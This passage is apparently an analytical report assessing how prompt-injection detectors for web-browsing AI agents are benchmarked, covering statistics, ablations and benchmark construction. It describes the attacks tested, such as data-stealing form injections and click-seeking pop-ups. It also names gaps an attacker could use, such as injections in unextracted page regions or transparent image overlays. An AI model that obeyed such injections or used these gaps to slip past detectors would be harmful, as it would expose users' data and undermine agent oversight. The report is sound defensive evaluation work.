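| GPT-4o, screenshot | 0.774 | 0.407 |
| BrowseSafe, segments | 0.743 | 0.454 |
| BrowseSafe, whole page | 0.719 | 0.433 |
| DataSentinel, segments | 0.601 | 0.821 |
| Fine-tuned LLaVA, screenshot | 0.591 | 0.389 |
| DataSentinel, whole page | 0.425 | 0.726 |
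| Flags every page | 0.500 | 0.747 |

WebSentinel leads in both columns, but its lead over PromptArmor on whole pages falls from 0.120 to 0.059 when the pages are pooled. Its lead on segments is 0.053. The relative difference is still large, since PromptArmor gets about 339 pages wrong and WebSentinel about 49.

The order of the other baselines changes completely between the unweighted mean and pooled accuracy. DataSentinel is far behind BrowseSafe in the unweighted mean and far ahead of it in pooled accuracy, because DataSentinel flagged every EIA page, along with most of the clean pages, while BrowseSafe missed three quarters of EIA. Neither average is much use for judging which detector is better. On whole pages, DataSentinel's pooled accuracy is lower than that of a program that flags everything.

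Pooled accuracy measures only what share of these particular pages a detector gets right. It would predict accuracy in use only if real pages came in the same proportions, with three quarters of them contaminated and most of the attacks from EIA, which no one expects. The unweighted mean better shows whether a detector copes with a range of attacks and page types, because one large set can't dominate the result. But it depends on how researchers divide the data. If Wang and colleagues had split VPI into pop-ups and messages, or merged the clean sets into one, the mean would have changed without any change in the detectors.

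Detection and false-alarm rates are easier to interpret separately. On the pooled pages, WebSentinel catches 98.9% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.7% of clean pages, compared with 91.8% and 2.8% for PromptArmor (own arithmetic). The detection rates still depend heavily on EIA, so they should appear alongside the results for each attack.

### Most of the lead comes from pop-ups

The Pop-up attack accounts for 0.064 of WebSentinel's 0.120 lead over PromptArmor. Without that set, the unweighted means are 0.991 and 0.929, a lead of 0.062. Pop-up also accounts for much of the lead when all the pages are pooled. WebSentinel then makes about 290 fewer mistakes than PromptArmor, and 139 of that difference comes from the 216 Pop-up pages (own arithmetic).

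This is a real weakness of PromptArmor, and a detector that fixes it is useful, but the fix may not require WebSentinel's full method. The injected pop-ups often contain a polite request to click something, which a short general prompt about malicious instructions doesn't cover very well. WebSentinel's prompt includes specific checks for whether a pop-up forces a click to an outside site and whether its message fits the page. Adding a sentence or two of the same advice might have improved PromptArmor considerably. Wang and colleagues didn't try this, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the two-step design and how much from telling the model what a malicious pop-up looks like.

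I'd also expect WebSentinel's lead on Pop-up pages to shrink if both detectors moved to a 2026 model. WebSentinel's score is already nearly perfect, so a better model could hardly raise it, while PromptArmor has plenty of room to improve. In *WebAgentGuard*, GPT-4.1 reached 90.45% accuracy on a version of the Pop-up attack that included both attacked and clean samples. The pages and the prompt were different, so this isn't directly comparable with PromptArmor's 35% detection rate with GPT-4o, but it suggests that a prompted model can recognise many of these pop-ups without WebSentinel's extraction step.

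Wang and colleagues tested WebSentinel with the extraction step, the page context and the detailed checks removed in turn, and it performed much worse each time. But they ran all three of these ablations on EIA and Mind2Web, the one pair of datasets where WebSentinel has almost no lead over PromptArmor, so the results do little to explain its lead on the other datasets.

The problem is clearest in the localisation results. On EIA, WebSentinel's Jaccard score, which measures how well the marked segments match the injected ones, falls from 0.981 to 0.179 when WebSentinel judges segments without the page. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that context is important. But PromptArmor also judged the extracted segments without the page, and it scored 0.977. So these injections can be located without context, and the ablation mainly shows that WebSentinel's own prompt doesn't work without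 it.

The ablation without detailed checks has a similar limitation. Its plain yes-or-no prompt missed 30% of EIA pages even with the extracted segments and the page as context, so it was far weaker than PromptArmor's prompt, which also calls for a simple verdict. The full detector's 29-point lead over this ablation therefore doesn't show that a list of checks is better than a good short prompt.

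Running the same ablations on Pop-up and VPI would be much more informative. The most useful test would combine WebSentinel's segments and page context with PromptArmor's prompt. If the miss rate on Pop-up fell from 56% to near zero, context would explain most of the gain there, whereas a rate still near 56% would mean the gain came from the checks.

### How large is the lead in localisation?

WebSentinel also has the best average Jaccard score, at 0.987. Wang and colleagues give its lead over the best baseline as 0.127, but their table lists PromptArmor on extracted segments at 0.850, which makes the lead 0.137. The smaller figure appears to be a slip, and it understates their result.

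The average is harder to interpret than the individual scores. Five of the ten sets are clean, and a method that marks nothing on a clean page scores 1. A program that never marked anything would therefore average 0.50, above PromptLocate's 0.173 (own arithmetic). PromptLocate did not affect its own scores on the clean sets, which equal DataSentinel's rates of correctly passing clean pages.

On the contaminated sets alone, WebSentinel averages 0.985 and PromptArmor with extracted segments averages 0.781 (averages calculated for this report). Most of this difference again comes from Pop-up, where the scores are 0.977 and 0.305. The two methods score nearly the same on EIA.

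### How much of the lead could be chance?

Several of the sets are small enough that a few pages matter. WebSentinel missed none of the 84 WASP pages, but its true miss rate on such pages needn't be zero. The usual approximation for a confidence interval is useless here, because with no errors it gives an interval of zero width. An exact calculation finds the highest miss rate $p$ that would still leave a 2.5% chance of no misses in 84 tries:

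$$(1-p)^{84}=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.043.$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from 0 to 4.3%. For the clean pages with pop-ups, where WebSentinel made one mistake in 70, the same method gives an interval from 0.04% to 7.7%. The published false positive rate of 1.4% is thus compatible with a detector that wrongly flags one such page in 13. (Both intervals are own arithmetic.)

These intervals assume that the pages are independent, which they probably aren't. For example, many of the clean emails and messages sit in the same few page templates. If a detector reacts to a template, its mistakes will cluster on the pages that share it, and the intervals will understate the uncertainty.

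Comparing two separate intervals also wastes information, because both detectors judged the same pages. McNemar's test uses this. It ignores the pages that both detectors get right or both get wrong and looks only at those where exactly one of them is wrong. If the detectors are equally good, each of these pages is like a coin toss. When PromptArmor alone is wrong on $b$ pages and WebSentinel alone on $c$, the exact two-sided p-value is

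$$p=\min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}\right).$$

A small p-value means that equally good detectors would rarely produce such a lopsided result. The test normally needs each detector's verdict on each page, which the paper doesn't include. But the totals limit how far the two detectors' mistakes can overlap, and this gives a range for $p$. On WASP, $p$ has only one possible value, because WebSentinel made no mistakes and PromptArmor made seven. All seven count in WebSentinel's favour, so $p = 2/2^7 \approx 0.016$. The table gives this report's own calculations of the ranges for the sets where the answer isn't obvious.

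| Set | PromptArmor mistakes | WebSentinel mistakes | Possible p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | about 46 | about 31 | below 0.001 to about 0.1 |
| WASP | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Clean, Mind2Web | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with pop-ups | 9 | 1 | 0.008 to 0.021 |
| Clean, comments and issues | 10 | 3 | 0.016 to 0.092 |
| Clean, WebInject pages before attack | 12 | 2 | 0.002 to 0.013 |
| Clean, emails and messages | 3 | 2 | 1 |

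On Pop-up, WebInject and VPI, chance can't plausibly explain the difference, no matter how the detectors' mistakes overlap. On EIA and the clean comment pages, it's impossible to tell without the verdicts for each page. Publishing those verdicts would take Wang and colleagues little effort and would settle the question. Running ten tests also calls for stronger evidence from each, since about one in twenty will fall below 0.05 by luck when there is no real difference. A common correction would lower the threshold to 0.005, which the difference on WASP wouldn't meet.

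Whether WebSentinel is better across datasets in general is a separate question. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two classifiers across datasets. The test ranks the differences between them on each dataset by size, ignoring direction, then checks whether the ranks in favour of one classifier add up to much more than those in favour of the other. Because it uses ranks, a huge difference on one dataset can't decide the result, so the test is well suited to a table where Pop-up dominates the average.

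WebSentinel does better on nine sets and ties on one. Leaving out the tie, the test gives $p = 2/2^9 \approx 0.004$ (own arithmetic). That looks like strong evidence, and it would survive a correction for comparing WebSentinel with all eight other methods in the table. (García and Herrera (2008) extend Demšar's procedures to papers that compare every classifier with every other, which would suit a benchmark with no favoured detector.)

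The ten sets make up only five detection problems, because each attack set and its clean counterpart are two halves of the same problem. For WebInject, the two halves even use the same pages. If we combine each pair, WebSentinel wins on all five problems, and the p-value is $2/2^5 \approx 0.06$. That is the lowest p-value the test can give with five problems, so five attacks are too few to support a general claim at the 0.05 level.

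### Did the designers build WebSentinel around the test?

All these calculations assume that the test pages are a fair sample of the pages WebSentinel might be used on. That assumption is a larger source of doubt, because Wang and colleagues designed WebSentinel with these five attacks in mind. A table in their paper matches each of the eight kinds of segment to the attacks that use it: forms and duplicate elements for EIA, comments and issues for WASP, emails and messages for VPI, pop-ups for Pop-up and VPI, and pixel modifications for WebInject. WebSentinel has an extraction rule for every attack in the test and none for other attacks.

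Some of the rules are very specific. The pixel rule targets the attack in *WebInject*, a paper also led by Xilong Wang. WebSentinel searches for the function that writes the changed pixels, not the pixels themselves, and then asks GPT-4o whether the extracted code uses functions such as putImageData, which largely repeats the search.

None of the 1,252 clean pages contains any pixel-modification code, so a one-line program that flags every page containing putImageData would catch all 712 WebInject pages with no false alarms (own arithmetic from the published segment counts). WebSentinel did slightly worse, missing about six of them, and PromptArmor missed about 81. WebSentinel's gain over PromptArmor on WebInject is real, but it's no evidence that extracting segments and checking them against the page is a good general method.

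Duplicate elements have the same problem. They appear only in the EIA pages, never in the clean ones. WebSentinel extracts an element as a duplicate because it shares an identifier with another, so every extracted duplicate fails the check for shared identifiers. Only the guard against false alarms can then keep a harmless duplicate from being flagged, and we can't tell from the test whether it does, because the test includes no harmless duplicates. Real sites sometimes repeat elements, such as a search box that appears in both the desktop and mobile menus.

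Harmless code that works with pixels is also common. *Canvassing the Fingerprinters* (Luo, Ritter and colleagues, 2025) found that 12.7% of the 20,000 most popular websites use canvas fingerprinting, in which a page draws a test image and uses the result to recognise the visitor's browser. This technique reads pixels rather than writing them, so WebSentinel's search for putImageData wouldn't necessarily detect it. But photo editors, games and some charts do write pixels directly, and the test doesn't show how often WebSentinel would wrongly flag them.

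Rules made for known attacks can also miss other attacks. WebSentinel has no segment type for a product description, a customer review, the body of an article or a page's footer. If an attacker puts an instruction in one of these, and it isn't inside a form or a pop-up, WebSentinel won't extract it, and $e$ in the formula above will be zero. It would also fail to extract comments on a forum whose code doesn't match any stored pattern. PromptArmor is less accurate on the test pages, but it processes the whole page, so it has a chance of detecting these instructions.

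Wang and colleagues left only one *WAInjectBench* attack out of their test: VWA-Adv, which works through a seller's product image. WebSentinel has no segment type for images. Omitting the attack is arguably reasonable, since a detector that reads HTML has no access to the caption a model will later write for an altered photo. But the test still includes only attacks that leave content WebSentinel's rules can find.

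Wang and colleagues don't say which pages they used to refine the prompt that finds pop-ups, and they don't mention a separate development set. The refined prompt found every pop-up on a set of clean pages that are also part of the final test. If they refined it on those pages, the perfect result shows only that they revised the prompt until it worked on them.

The analyser's prompt contains a small hint of the same thing. To prevent false alarms, it gives tesla.com as an example of a trustworthy site that a form may send data to. The example is oddly specific, and it looks like a correction that someone added after a false alarm on a real page. That page may well have come from outside the test set, but readers can't tell without a description of the development data.

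There are still good reasons to use known attack patterns. Antivirus programs have relied on them for decades, and published attacks are still worth defending against. Some of WebSentinel's patterns also describe things an attacker can't easily do without. An attacker who wants to steal typed data through a page needs somewhere for the agent to type it, and one who can only post comments has to put the injection in a post or comment. A company that protects an agent on a few dozen sites could write extraction rules for all of them and update the rules when the sites change. The general checks, such as whether a segment repeats something already on the page, could catch attacks that no one anticipated when writing the checks.

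The putImageData rule is a weaker example, because an attacker might be able to display the same pixels by laying a nearly transparent image over the page. Such a rule is worth having in a deployed product, where it has almost no downside, but in an experiment it makes WebSentinel's score on WebInject a poor guide to its score on new attacks of the same kind.

Known patterns are therefore a legitimate part of a detector, but they change what a comparison can show. WebSentinel's rules and prompts describe all five attacks in detail, while PromptArmor was given only a general request to look for injections. The result shows that a detector designed for these attacks does better on them than a general one, as most people would have expected. To test whether WebSentinel also does better on attacks it wasn't designed for, Wang and colleagues could write the rules and prompts using only four of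 the attacks, test on the fifth, and repeat this for each attack. WebSentinel would presumably miss nearly all of WebInject in that test, because only the pixel rule extracts the script. It might do much better on WASP or VPI, because both put similar instructions in ordinary comments and messages.

A new collection of attacks would be an even stronger test. Chen and colleagues built *BrowseSafe++* from 38,675 attacked pages, which they break down by type of website, position of the injection and goal of the attacker. They note that attacks on real websites can follow a different distribution from those in a benchmark, so a detector's score may not indicate how it performs in deployment. That could apply to *BrowseSafe++* too, but WebSentinel's designers couldn't have fitted their February rules to a benchmark that appeared in October. Running WebSentinel and PromptArmor on it, with the same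 model and the February rules unchanged, would show how often the extraction step misses an injection in a place its designers didn't anticipate.

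## Is it fair to train the new detector on the benchmark and not the baselines?

WebSentinel's designers hand-wrote rules for the attacks in their test, whereas BrowseSafe learned the attacks in its test through training. To build BrowseSafe, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, on 11,039 pages from their benchmark, BrowseSafe-Bench, and tested it on the other 3,680. It reached an F1 of 0.904, compared with 0.863 for the best prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 0.360 for Prompt Guard 2. None of the baselines was trained on the benchmark.

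A lead of this kind mixes two things, the method and the data. Let $S(m,d)$ be the F1 of method $m$ after training on data $d$. If $B$ is the benchmark's training half and $G$ is the general data that a baseline's makers used, then

$$S(\text{new},B)-S(\text{old},G)=\big[S(\text{new},B)-S(\text{old},B)\big]+\big[S(\text{old},B)-S(\text{old},G)\big].$$

The first bracket is the gain from the method and the second is the gain from the data. For Prompt Guard 2, the two add up to 0.544 (own arithmetic), but the published results don't show how much each contributes. Measuring that would require fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on the same 11,039 pages.

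Zhang and colleagues write that most of the models they benchmarked would match or beat BrowseSafe if fine-tuned on this dataset. If that's right, the first bracket is zero or negative for most of the baselines, and the data account for BrowseSafe's whole lead over them. They say their aim is to measure how much fine-tuning helps, so that developers can weigh the gain against the effort.

Their table also leaves out Qwen3-30B-A3B before fine-tuning, which would be the simplest check on what training added. *BrowseSafe++* partly fills this gap with a test of an untuned model of the same type. On HTML pages, that model had an F1 of 0.69, barely above the 0.67 of a program that flags everything. The test used different pages from the benchmark, but training probably turned a nearly useless detector into the best one in the table.

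### What BrowseSafe does with unfamiliar attacks

Zhang and colleagues trained more versions of BrowseSafe, leaving some kinds of examples out of the training data for each, then tested each version on the kinds it hadn't seen.

| Missing from the training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary split) | 0.905 |
| Some websites | 0.935 |
| Some attack types | 0.863 |
| Some placements of the injection | 0.788 |

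BrowseSafe can't really be better at unfamiliar websites than familiar ones, so the held-out sites must have been easier. The four scores come from different test pages, and a three-point gap between them means little. Still, the result is good evidence that BrowseSafe didn't succeed by memorising sites.

Attack types are the methods used to persuade the agent, such as a fake important message or a hypothetical question. On unfamiliar types, BrowseSafe scored 0.863, the same as Sonnet 4.5 on the full test, so its lead disappeared. Placements are the parts of the page that contain the injection, such as an HTML comment, a hidden form field or a rewritten paragraph. On unfamiliar placements, BrowseSafe scored lower than every Claude and full-size GPT-5 setting did on the full test.

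The prompted models might have scored lower on those pages too. Averaged over all the models, balanced accuracy was 92% for injections in data attributes, which browsers don't display, but about 75% for injections in rewritten paragraphs. If the held-out placements were mostly in rewritten paragraphs, BrowseSafe's score dropped partly because those pages were harder. Zhang and colleagues don't say which placements they held out and didn't score the prompted models separately on the same pages.

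Even the held-out attacks came from the same generator, on pages built from the same eight template styles. A tougher test is to run BrowseSafe on another group's pages, as Wang and colleagues did. When given whole pages, it missed 74% of EIA, 87% of Pop-up and 89% of WebInject, but only 10% of VPI and 7% of WASP.

Some of these misses fall outside what BrowseSafe was built to detect. Its designers exclude malicious images and other inputs aimed at vision models, and this exclusion covers WebInject. EIA is a less clear case. BrowseSafe looks for malicious instructions in page content, and most EIA injections contain none. In *WAInjectBench*, 25% of the EIA texts have an explicit instruction. BrowseSafe caught 26% of the EIA pages, so it may have caught roughly those that give the agent an order, although the share with explicit instructions could differ between the two collections. But EIA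 steals personal data, and the BrowseSafe paper lists the disclosure of sensitive information among the harms the detector is meant to prevent.

The result on Pop-up is harder to excuse. The attack is text and contains an explicit instruction, and the BrowseSafe paper covers attackers who control the page and lists click fraud among the harms. The most likely explanation is the training data. Zhang and colleagues say that nearly all of their attacks aim to send data to the attacker, while a pop-up is only meant to get a click.

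PromptArmor used an older model and no training, yet it did far better than BrowseSafe on EIA and WebInject and somewhat better on Pop-up. BrowseSafe was ahead on VPI, where it missed half as many pages as PromptArmor, and slightly ahead on WASP. Both put commands in messages, comments or pop-ups, much like the attacks BrowseSafe was trained on. Training seems to have helped with attacks of this kind, but its effect was narrower than you would expect from BrowseSafe's score on BrowseSafe-Bench.

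### How *BrowseSafe++* pairs its pages

A trained detector can also score well by learning accidental differences between attacked and clean pages. Zhang and colleagues saw a version of this when their models, given only simple injections, memorised common attack vocabulary. They therefore included harmless elements that resemble attacks in both kinds of page.

Chen and colleagues go further in *BrowseSafe++*. Each attacked page comes with a control, which is the same page without the injection. They built the 38,675 pairs in seven steps:

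1. Collect 1,152,315 pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and that its classifier or its search patterns had marked as suspicious. Add the source pages for 7,297 attacks from the first BrowseSafe.
2. Remove duplicate pages by hashing, and mask personal information.
3. Ask GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, twice each, whether the page contains an injection that tries to redirect an agent. Keep it if at least four of the six votes are yes. Of the 1,092,957 collected pages left after step 2, only 58,036, or 5.3%, passed.
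4. Have Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the rest of the page with invented names, brands and text. Claude Sonnet 5 checks the result, and people inspect about a tenth of the pages.
5. Insert the original injection, word for word, into the rewritten page. The version without it is the control.
6. Produce the four page views. Sonnet 5 checks that the injection appears in every view of the attacked page and that the control is benign in every view. If a pair fails, move the injection to another place and try again.
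7. Run final checks on the text, the code and privacy, then assign 29,500 pairs to training and 9,175 to testing.

Of the final pairs, 32,187 carry injections from live websites and 6,488 carry injections from the first BrowseSafe. The real injections are a big improvement on invented ones, but they exclude any attack that the agent's classifier and search patterns both missed, or that most of the voting models failed to recognise. This may be partly why 96% of the injections are explicitly worded, compared with 60% in the first BrowseSafe's test set (own arithmetic). Quiet attacks like a fake address field are probably rare in both the training and the test pages, so the test can't show whether the trained detector would miss them.

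### The pairwise training loss

BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. Let $f(x)$ be the raw score that a detector gives page $x$, with higher meaning more suspicious. For an attacked page $x^+$ and its control $x^-$, training minimises

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^+),1)+\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^-),0)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Softplus}\big(m-f(x^+)+f(x^-)\big).$$

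Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual penalty for a wrong or unsure classification, and it applies to each page separately. The last term compares the attacked page with its control, using $\mathrm{Softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$. It is small when the attacked page outscores its control by well over the margin $m$. For the text detector, $m$ is 0.5 and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.75. A gap of 0.2 between the two scores gives a penalty of 0.85 before weighting, and a gap of 4 gives 0.03.

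If a page's score is the sum of a part $s$ from the page itself and a part $r$ from the injection, the attacked page scores $s+r$ and the control scores $s$, so the difference between them is $r$. A detector that learned to distrust all forum pages would raise $s$ on both pages and leave the difference unchanged. Real detectors don't simply add up their evidence, but the same reasoning applies.

The text detector trains on a crop around the injection and the matching crop from the control. The injection's location on a new page is unknown, so the detector scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score for the page.

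Pairing removes differences in topic, layout and source between the two classes, but it can't remove traces of the insertion itself, because the control has no insertion. If the procedure leaves a consistent mark in the code, such as an odd tag or line break, a detector could learn the mark. The results give some reason to check whether this happened.

| F1, out of 100 | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
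|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 91.6 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| Lead (own arithmetic) | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

GPT-6 Astra did about equally well on all three views, but the trained detector did five points better on HTML than on the other two. HTML tags may help it for a legitimate reason, for instance by separating what a visitor wrote from what the site wrote. Or it may have learned to detect a trace of the insertion that disappears in Markdown. Chen and colleagues could test this by inserting a harmless passage into each control in exactly the same way as the injections. If the detector began to flag those controls, it would be reacting to the insertion.

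### What did BrowseSafe-Guard compete against?

Jev 1.13 is the only one of the sixteen baselines that is purely a detector. Its F1 on HTML was 89.2, not far behind GPT-6 Astra, but that score excludes the 12% of HTML pages that were too long for it. Chen and colleagues flagged a page whenever the probability Jev returned was 0.5 or more, but they used pairs from the training data to set BrowseSafe-Guard's threshold for each view.

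The baselines don't include Prompt Guard 2, DataSentinel or the first BrowseSafe, even in the appendix. The first BrowseSafe would be the most natural baseline, but it had already trained on many of the 6,488 older injections, so a fair comparison would use only the pairs from live websites.

The prompted models also got less complete instructions than in the first *BrowseSafe* paper. That paper prints only an excerpt of its detection prompt, with an ellipsis in place of the steps for analysing a page. Chen and colleagues used the excerpt word for word, so GPT-6 Astra and the other models were told to think through "these steps", followed by three dots. The excerpt has a single worked example and refers to HTML, but Chen and colleagues used it for every page view. A capable model can probably manage without the steps, but the prompted models still had only an incomplete prompt, while the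 new detector had 29,500 pairs to learn from.

On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard scored 93.3, and the best of the four prompted models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 78.7. The other three were Qwen3-VL 30B, GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger models from the text test, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, weren't tested on screenshots, so the 14.6-point lead is over a weaker group of models.

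### Models that helped build the test

GPT-5.5 cast two of the six votes on each page and was also one of the tested models. A page it rejected twice stayed only if the other two models both accepted it twice. The attacked pages therefore over-represent injections that GPT-5.5 recognises, which should raise its detection rate.

The effect is probably small. GPT-5.5 caught about 97.6% of the attacks on HTML, while Sonnet 5, which had no vote, caught about 98.9%. BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 98.0% (all three rates are calculated here from the published accuracies and false positive rates). The overlap favours GPT-5.5, so it can't explain why GPT-5.5 lost. Because BrowseSafe-Guard and GPT-5.5 caught similar shares of the attacks, BrowseSafe-Guard's lead on HTML comes almost entirely from raising fewer false alarms, and the comparison depends heavily on whether the controls really are free of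 attacks.

A pair entered the benchmark only if Sonnet 5 classified the control as benign in all four views. But under the test prompt, Sonnet 5 flagged 25% of the controls when they were presented as HTML, 21% as Markdown and 28% as accessibility trees.

Sonnet 5 did different tasks during construction and in the test. During construction, it had to confirm that a known injection had survived in one page of a pair and that the other page was benign. Chen and colleagues don't print the prompt for this check, but it presumably made clear which injection to look for. In the test, Sonnet 5 received one view of one page, with no information about the injection or the user's task, and had to apply a broad policy against manipulating agents and sending data to illegitimate domains. Confirming that a known injection is absent is much easier than deciding that nothing on a page breaks such a policy.

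The rewriting may have made the second task harder still. Haiku 4.5 replaced real brands with invented ones, and the web and email addresses on the pages are synthetic too. The test prompt tells the model to watch for fake services and lookalike domains, and its one example of an attack is a polite sentence with an email address at such a domain. A harmless contact address on a rewritten page could look much the same. BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on 29,500 control pages of this kind, so it could have learned that invented addresses don't indicate an attack in this benchmark, which would help very little on real websites.

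This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only about 4% of the controls with the same prompt. Some controls may also contain leftover text that should be flagged, in which case Sonnet 5 was right the second time. The models had to explain every verdict, so reading a hundred of Sonnet 5's explanations for flagged controls would probably show why it flagged them.

### A good score on familiar data

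A small experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a high score can mean little when training and test data come from the same source. They split each attack's samples in half, trained the embedding classifier on one half of a single attack's samples and half of the clean samples, and tested it on the remaining halves of all the attacks. The version trained on WASP caught 90% of the WASP test samples but none from any other attack, and it raised no false alarms.

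Half of the WASP segments is only 42 examples, and a random split of these hand-written injections probably put similar examples in both the training and test sets. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure on other attacks to differences in how attackers write. Under either explanation, the classifier had learned to recognize WASP's examples, and anyone who saw only the WASP result would have thought it an excellent detector.

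The image version, a CLIP classifier trained on EIA screenshots, caught more of the attacks in WASP and VPI, but it also wrongly flagged 11% of clean screenshots. The versions with few false alarms transferred poorly.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies a more systematic test, called leave-one-dataset-out, to classifiers of malicious prompts in general. A classifier is trained on 16 of 17 datasets and tested on the remaining one, repeating until each dataset has been left out once. Together, the datasets contain 105,000 samples of jailbreaks, indirect injections, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless text.

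Six of the datasets in the collection contain only malicious samples and five contain only benign ones. Under an ordinary random split, a classifier can label every text in those eleven correctly by recognising which dataset it came from, without learning to detect attacks. Leaving a dataset out of training removes this shortcut.

The datasets still have to be separate. Gandalf and Mosscap use identical system prompts about protecting a password, so *When Benchmarks Lie* merges them for this test. Otherwise the classifier could train on one and be tested on the other, which is very similar. The test is also limited when the left-out dataset has only malicious samples. It then measures the detection rate but not the false positive rate, so a classifier that flags everything would get a perfect score.

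*BrowseSafe++* has no comparable test for its trained detector. Chen and colleagues report no results for BrowseSafe-Guard on anyone else's data and no search for near-copies between the training and test pairs. Identical injections aren't a big problem. The 32,187 pairs from live websites contain at least 30,552 distinct injections, so at most about 5% are repeats (own arithmetic). But near-copies could still be common, because attackers copy one another and an injection counts as distinct even if only a name or web address has changed.

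Chen and colleagues could run a stricter test without new data. Every injection from a live website has a date, and they point out that this allows testing on attacks observed after a cutoff. They could train on everything up to June 2026 and test on the 3,761 distinct injections first seen between July and September. Those injections would still have passed through the same filters and rewriting as the training data, so pages from another group would be a better test.

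### When should the baselines get the same training?

It's reasonable to train only the new detector on the benchmark when the data are the paper's contribution. Collecting tens of thousands of real injections and building a matching clean page for each is harder than most changes to a detector's design, and training a detector on them is a natural way to show how useful they are. The comparison also matches the choice a developer has today between prompting a large model, downloading Prompt Guard 2 as Meta released it, and using the new detector. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics card, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. A developer whose pages resemble the benchmark's could save a lot of money, whatever the reason for the detector's good scores.

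A claim about the method needs further tests. Chen and colleagues give good reasons for their pairwise loss, but they don't report a version of BrowseSafe-Guard without it. Training the same model on the same pairs with $\lambda$ set to zero would show how much the comparison term adds. Training on attacked and clean pages that aren't twins would show how much the pairing adds. Without these tests, we can't rule out that a plain classifier trained on the same pages would have scored just as well.

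Prompt Guard 2 should also be trained on the benchmark. Its small size doesn't prevent this, because BrowseSafe-Guard itself reads pages in windows of 512 tokens, which a BERT-type model can usually handle. With at most 86 million parameters, Prompt Guard 2 would also take far less compute to train than the models that outperformed it. Outsiders can't always retrain a commercial model like GPT-6 Astra, but they can give it the full prompt and a dozen pairs from the training data as examples.

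Some researchers would object that a retrained Prompt Guard 2 is no longer the baseline people know. That's a good reason to report it next to the original, whose results show what developers get if they download it today. Retraining would also show only which detector learns the benchmark better, not which is better on the web at large. Liu and colleagues' classifier learned WASP very well from 42 examples, so the retrained baseline and the new detector would both still need a test on pages from another source.

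## At what false-alarm rate should detectors be compared?

On the Markdown pages of *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-6 Astra caught about 96.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 15.1% of the clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard, the trained detector, caught about 93.8% and wrongly flagged 7.4%. BrowseSafe-Guard has the higher F1, but it may only have a stricter threshold and be no better at separating attacked pages from clean ones. With a lower threshold, it might catch more attacks than GPT-6 Astra or still catch fewer.

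The results table that Chen and colleagues published gives accuracy and the false positive rate (FPR). The true positive rate (TPR) follows from these because half of the test pages contain an attack:

$$\text{TPR} = 2\cdot\text{accuracy} - 1 + \text{FPR}.$$

One TPR and one FPR per detector are enough to rank two detectors only when one does at least as well on both rates. Otherwise we need each detector's curve of TPR against FPR across all thresholds, or at least their TPRs at the same FPR. Chen and colleagues also scored BrowseSafe-Guard at a stricter threshold, which gives part of its curve.

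| Detector, on Markdown | Attacks caught (own arithmetic) | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.7% | 15.1% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, usual threshold | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, strict threshold | 83.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.8% | 3.8% |

At its usual threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard catches more attacks than Claude Opus 5.5 but raises more false alarms, so the two can't be ranked. At the strict threshold, it catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms, so it is the better detector on these pages.

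The published numbers don't show whether BrowseSafe-Guard would match GPT-6 Astra's TPR of 96.7% at the same FPR, 15.1%. Flagging a random 8% of the pages it now passes would raise BrowseSafe-Guard's FPR to 15.1% and its TPR to 94.3% (own arithmetic). A lower threshold should do better than random flagging, but it might not reach 96.7%. Chen and colleagues have the scores, so they could check by testing one more threshold.

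Moving the trained detector's threshold is the easiest way to compare it with a model that only answers yes or no. When both detectors are prompted models, researchers have to create more operating points. They could ask for a suspicion score from 0 to 100, or run each model several times and vary how many "yes" answers are needed to flag a page. Six runs give up to six operating points but take six times the compute. The answers also have to vary between runs, and a model set to always give its most likely answer will mostly repeat the same one.

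Prompt wording controls a detector's false-alarm rate less reliably than a threshold does. Every model in *BrowseSafe++* received the same instruction to prefer "safe", but Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% of the clean HTML pages and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67%.

### When attacks are rare

Most pages that an agent reads contain no attack. If a share $\pi$ of pages contains an attack, the precision of a detector's alarms is

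$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

The next table applies the HTML results to 100,000 pages, assuming that one in 1,000 (100 pages) contains an attack. All figures except those in the F1 column are this report's own calculations, rounded.

| Detector, on HTML | F1 in the test | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
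| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 97 | 14,300 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 80 | 4,000 | 2% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, usual threshold | 98.3 | 98 | 1,350 | 6.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, strict threshold | 98.2 | 97 | 830 | 10.5% |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by five points of F1 in the test, but by our calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 would lead if fewer than about 31% of the pages contained an attack. The strict threshold for BrowseSafe-Guard gives a slightly lower F1, but it removes more than a third of the false alarms and misses only about one more attack in 100.

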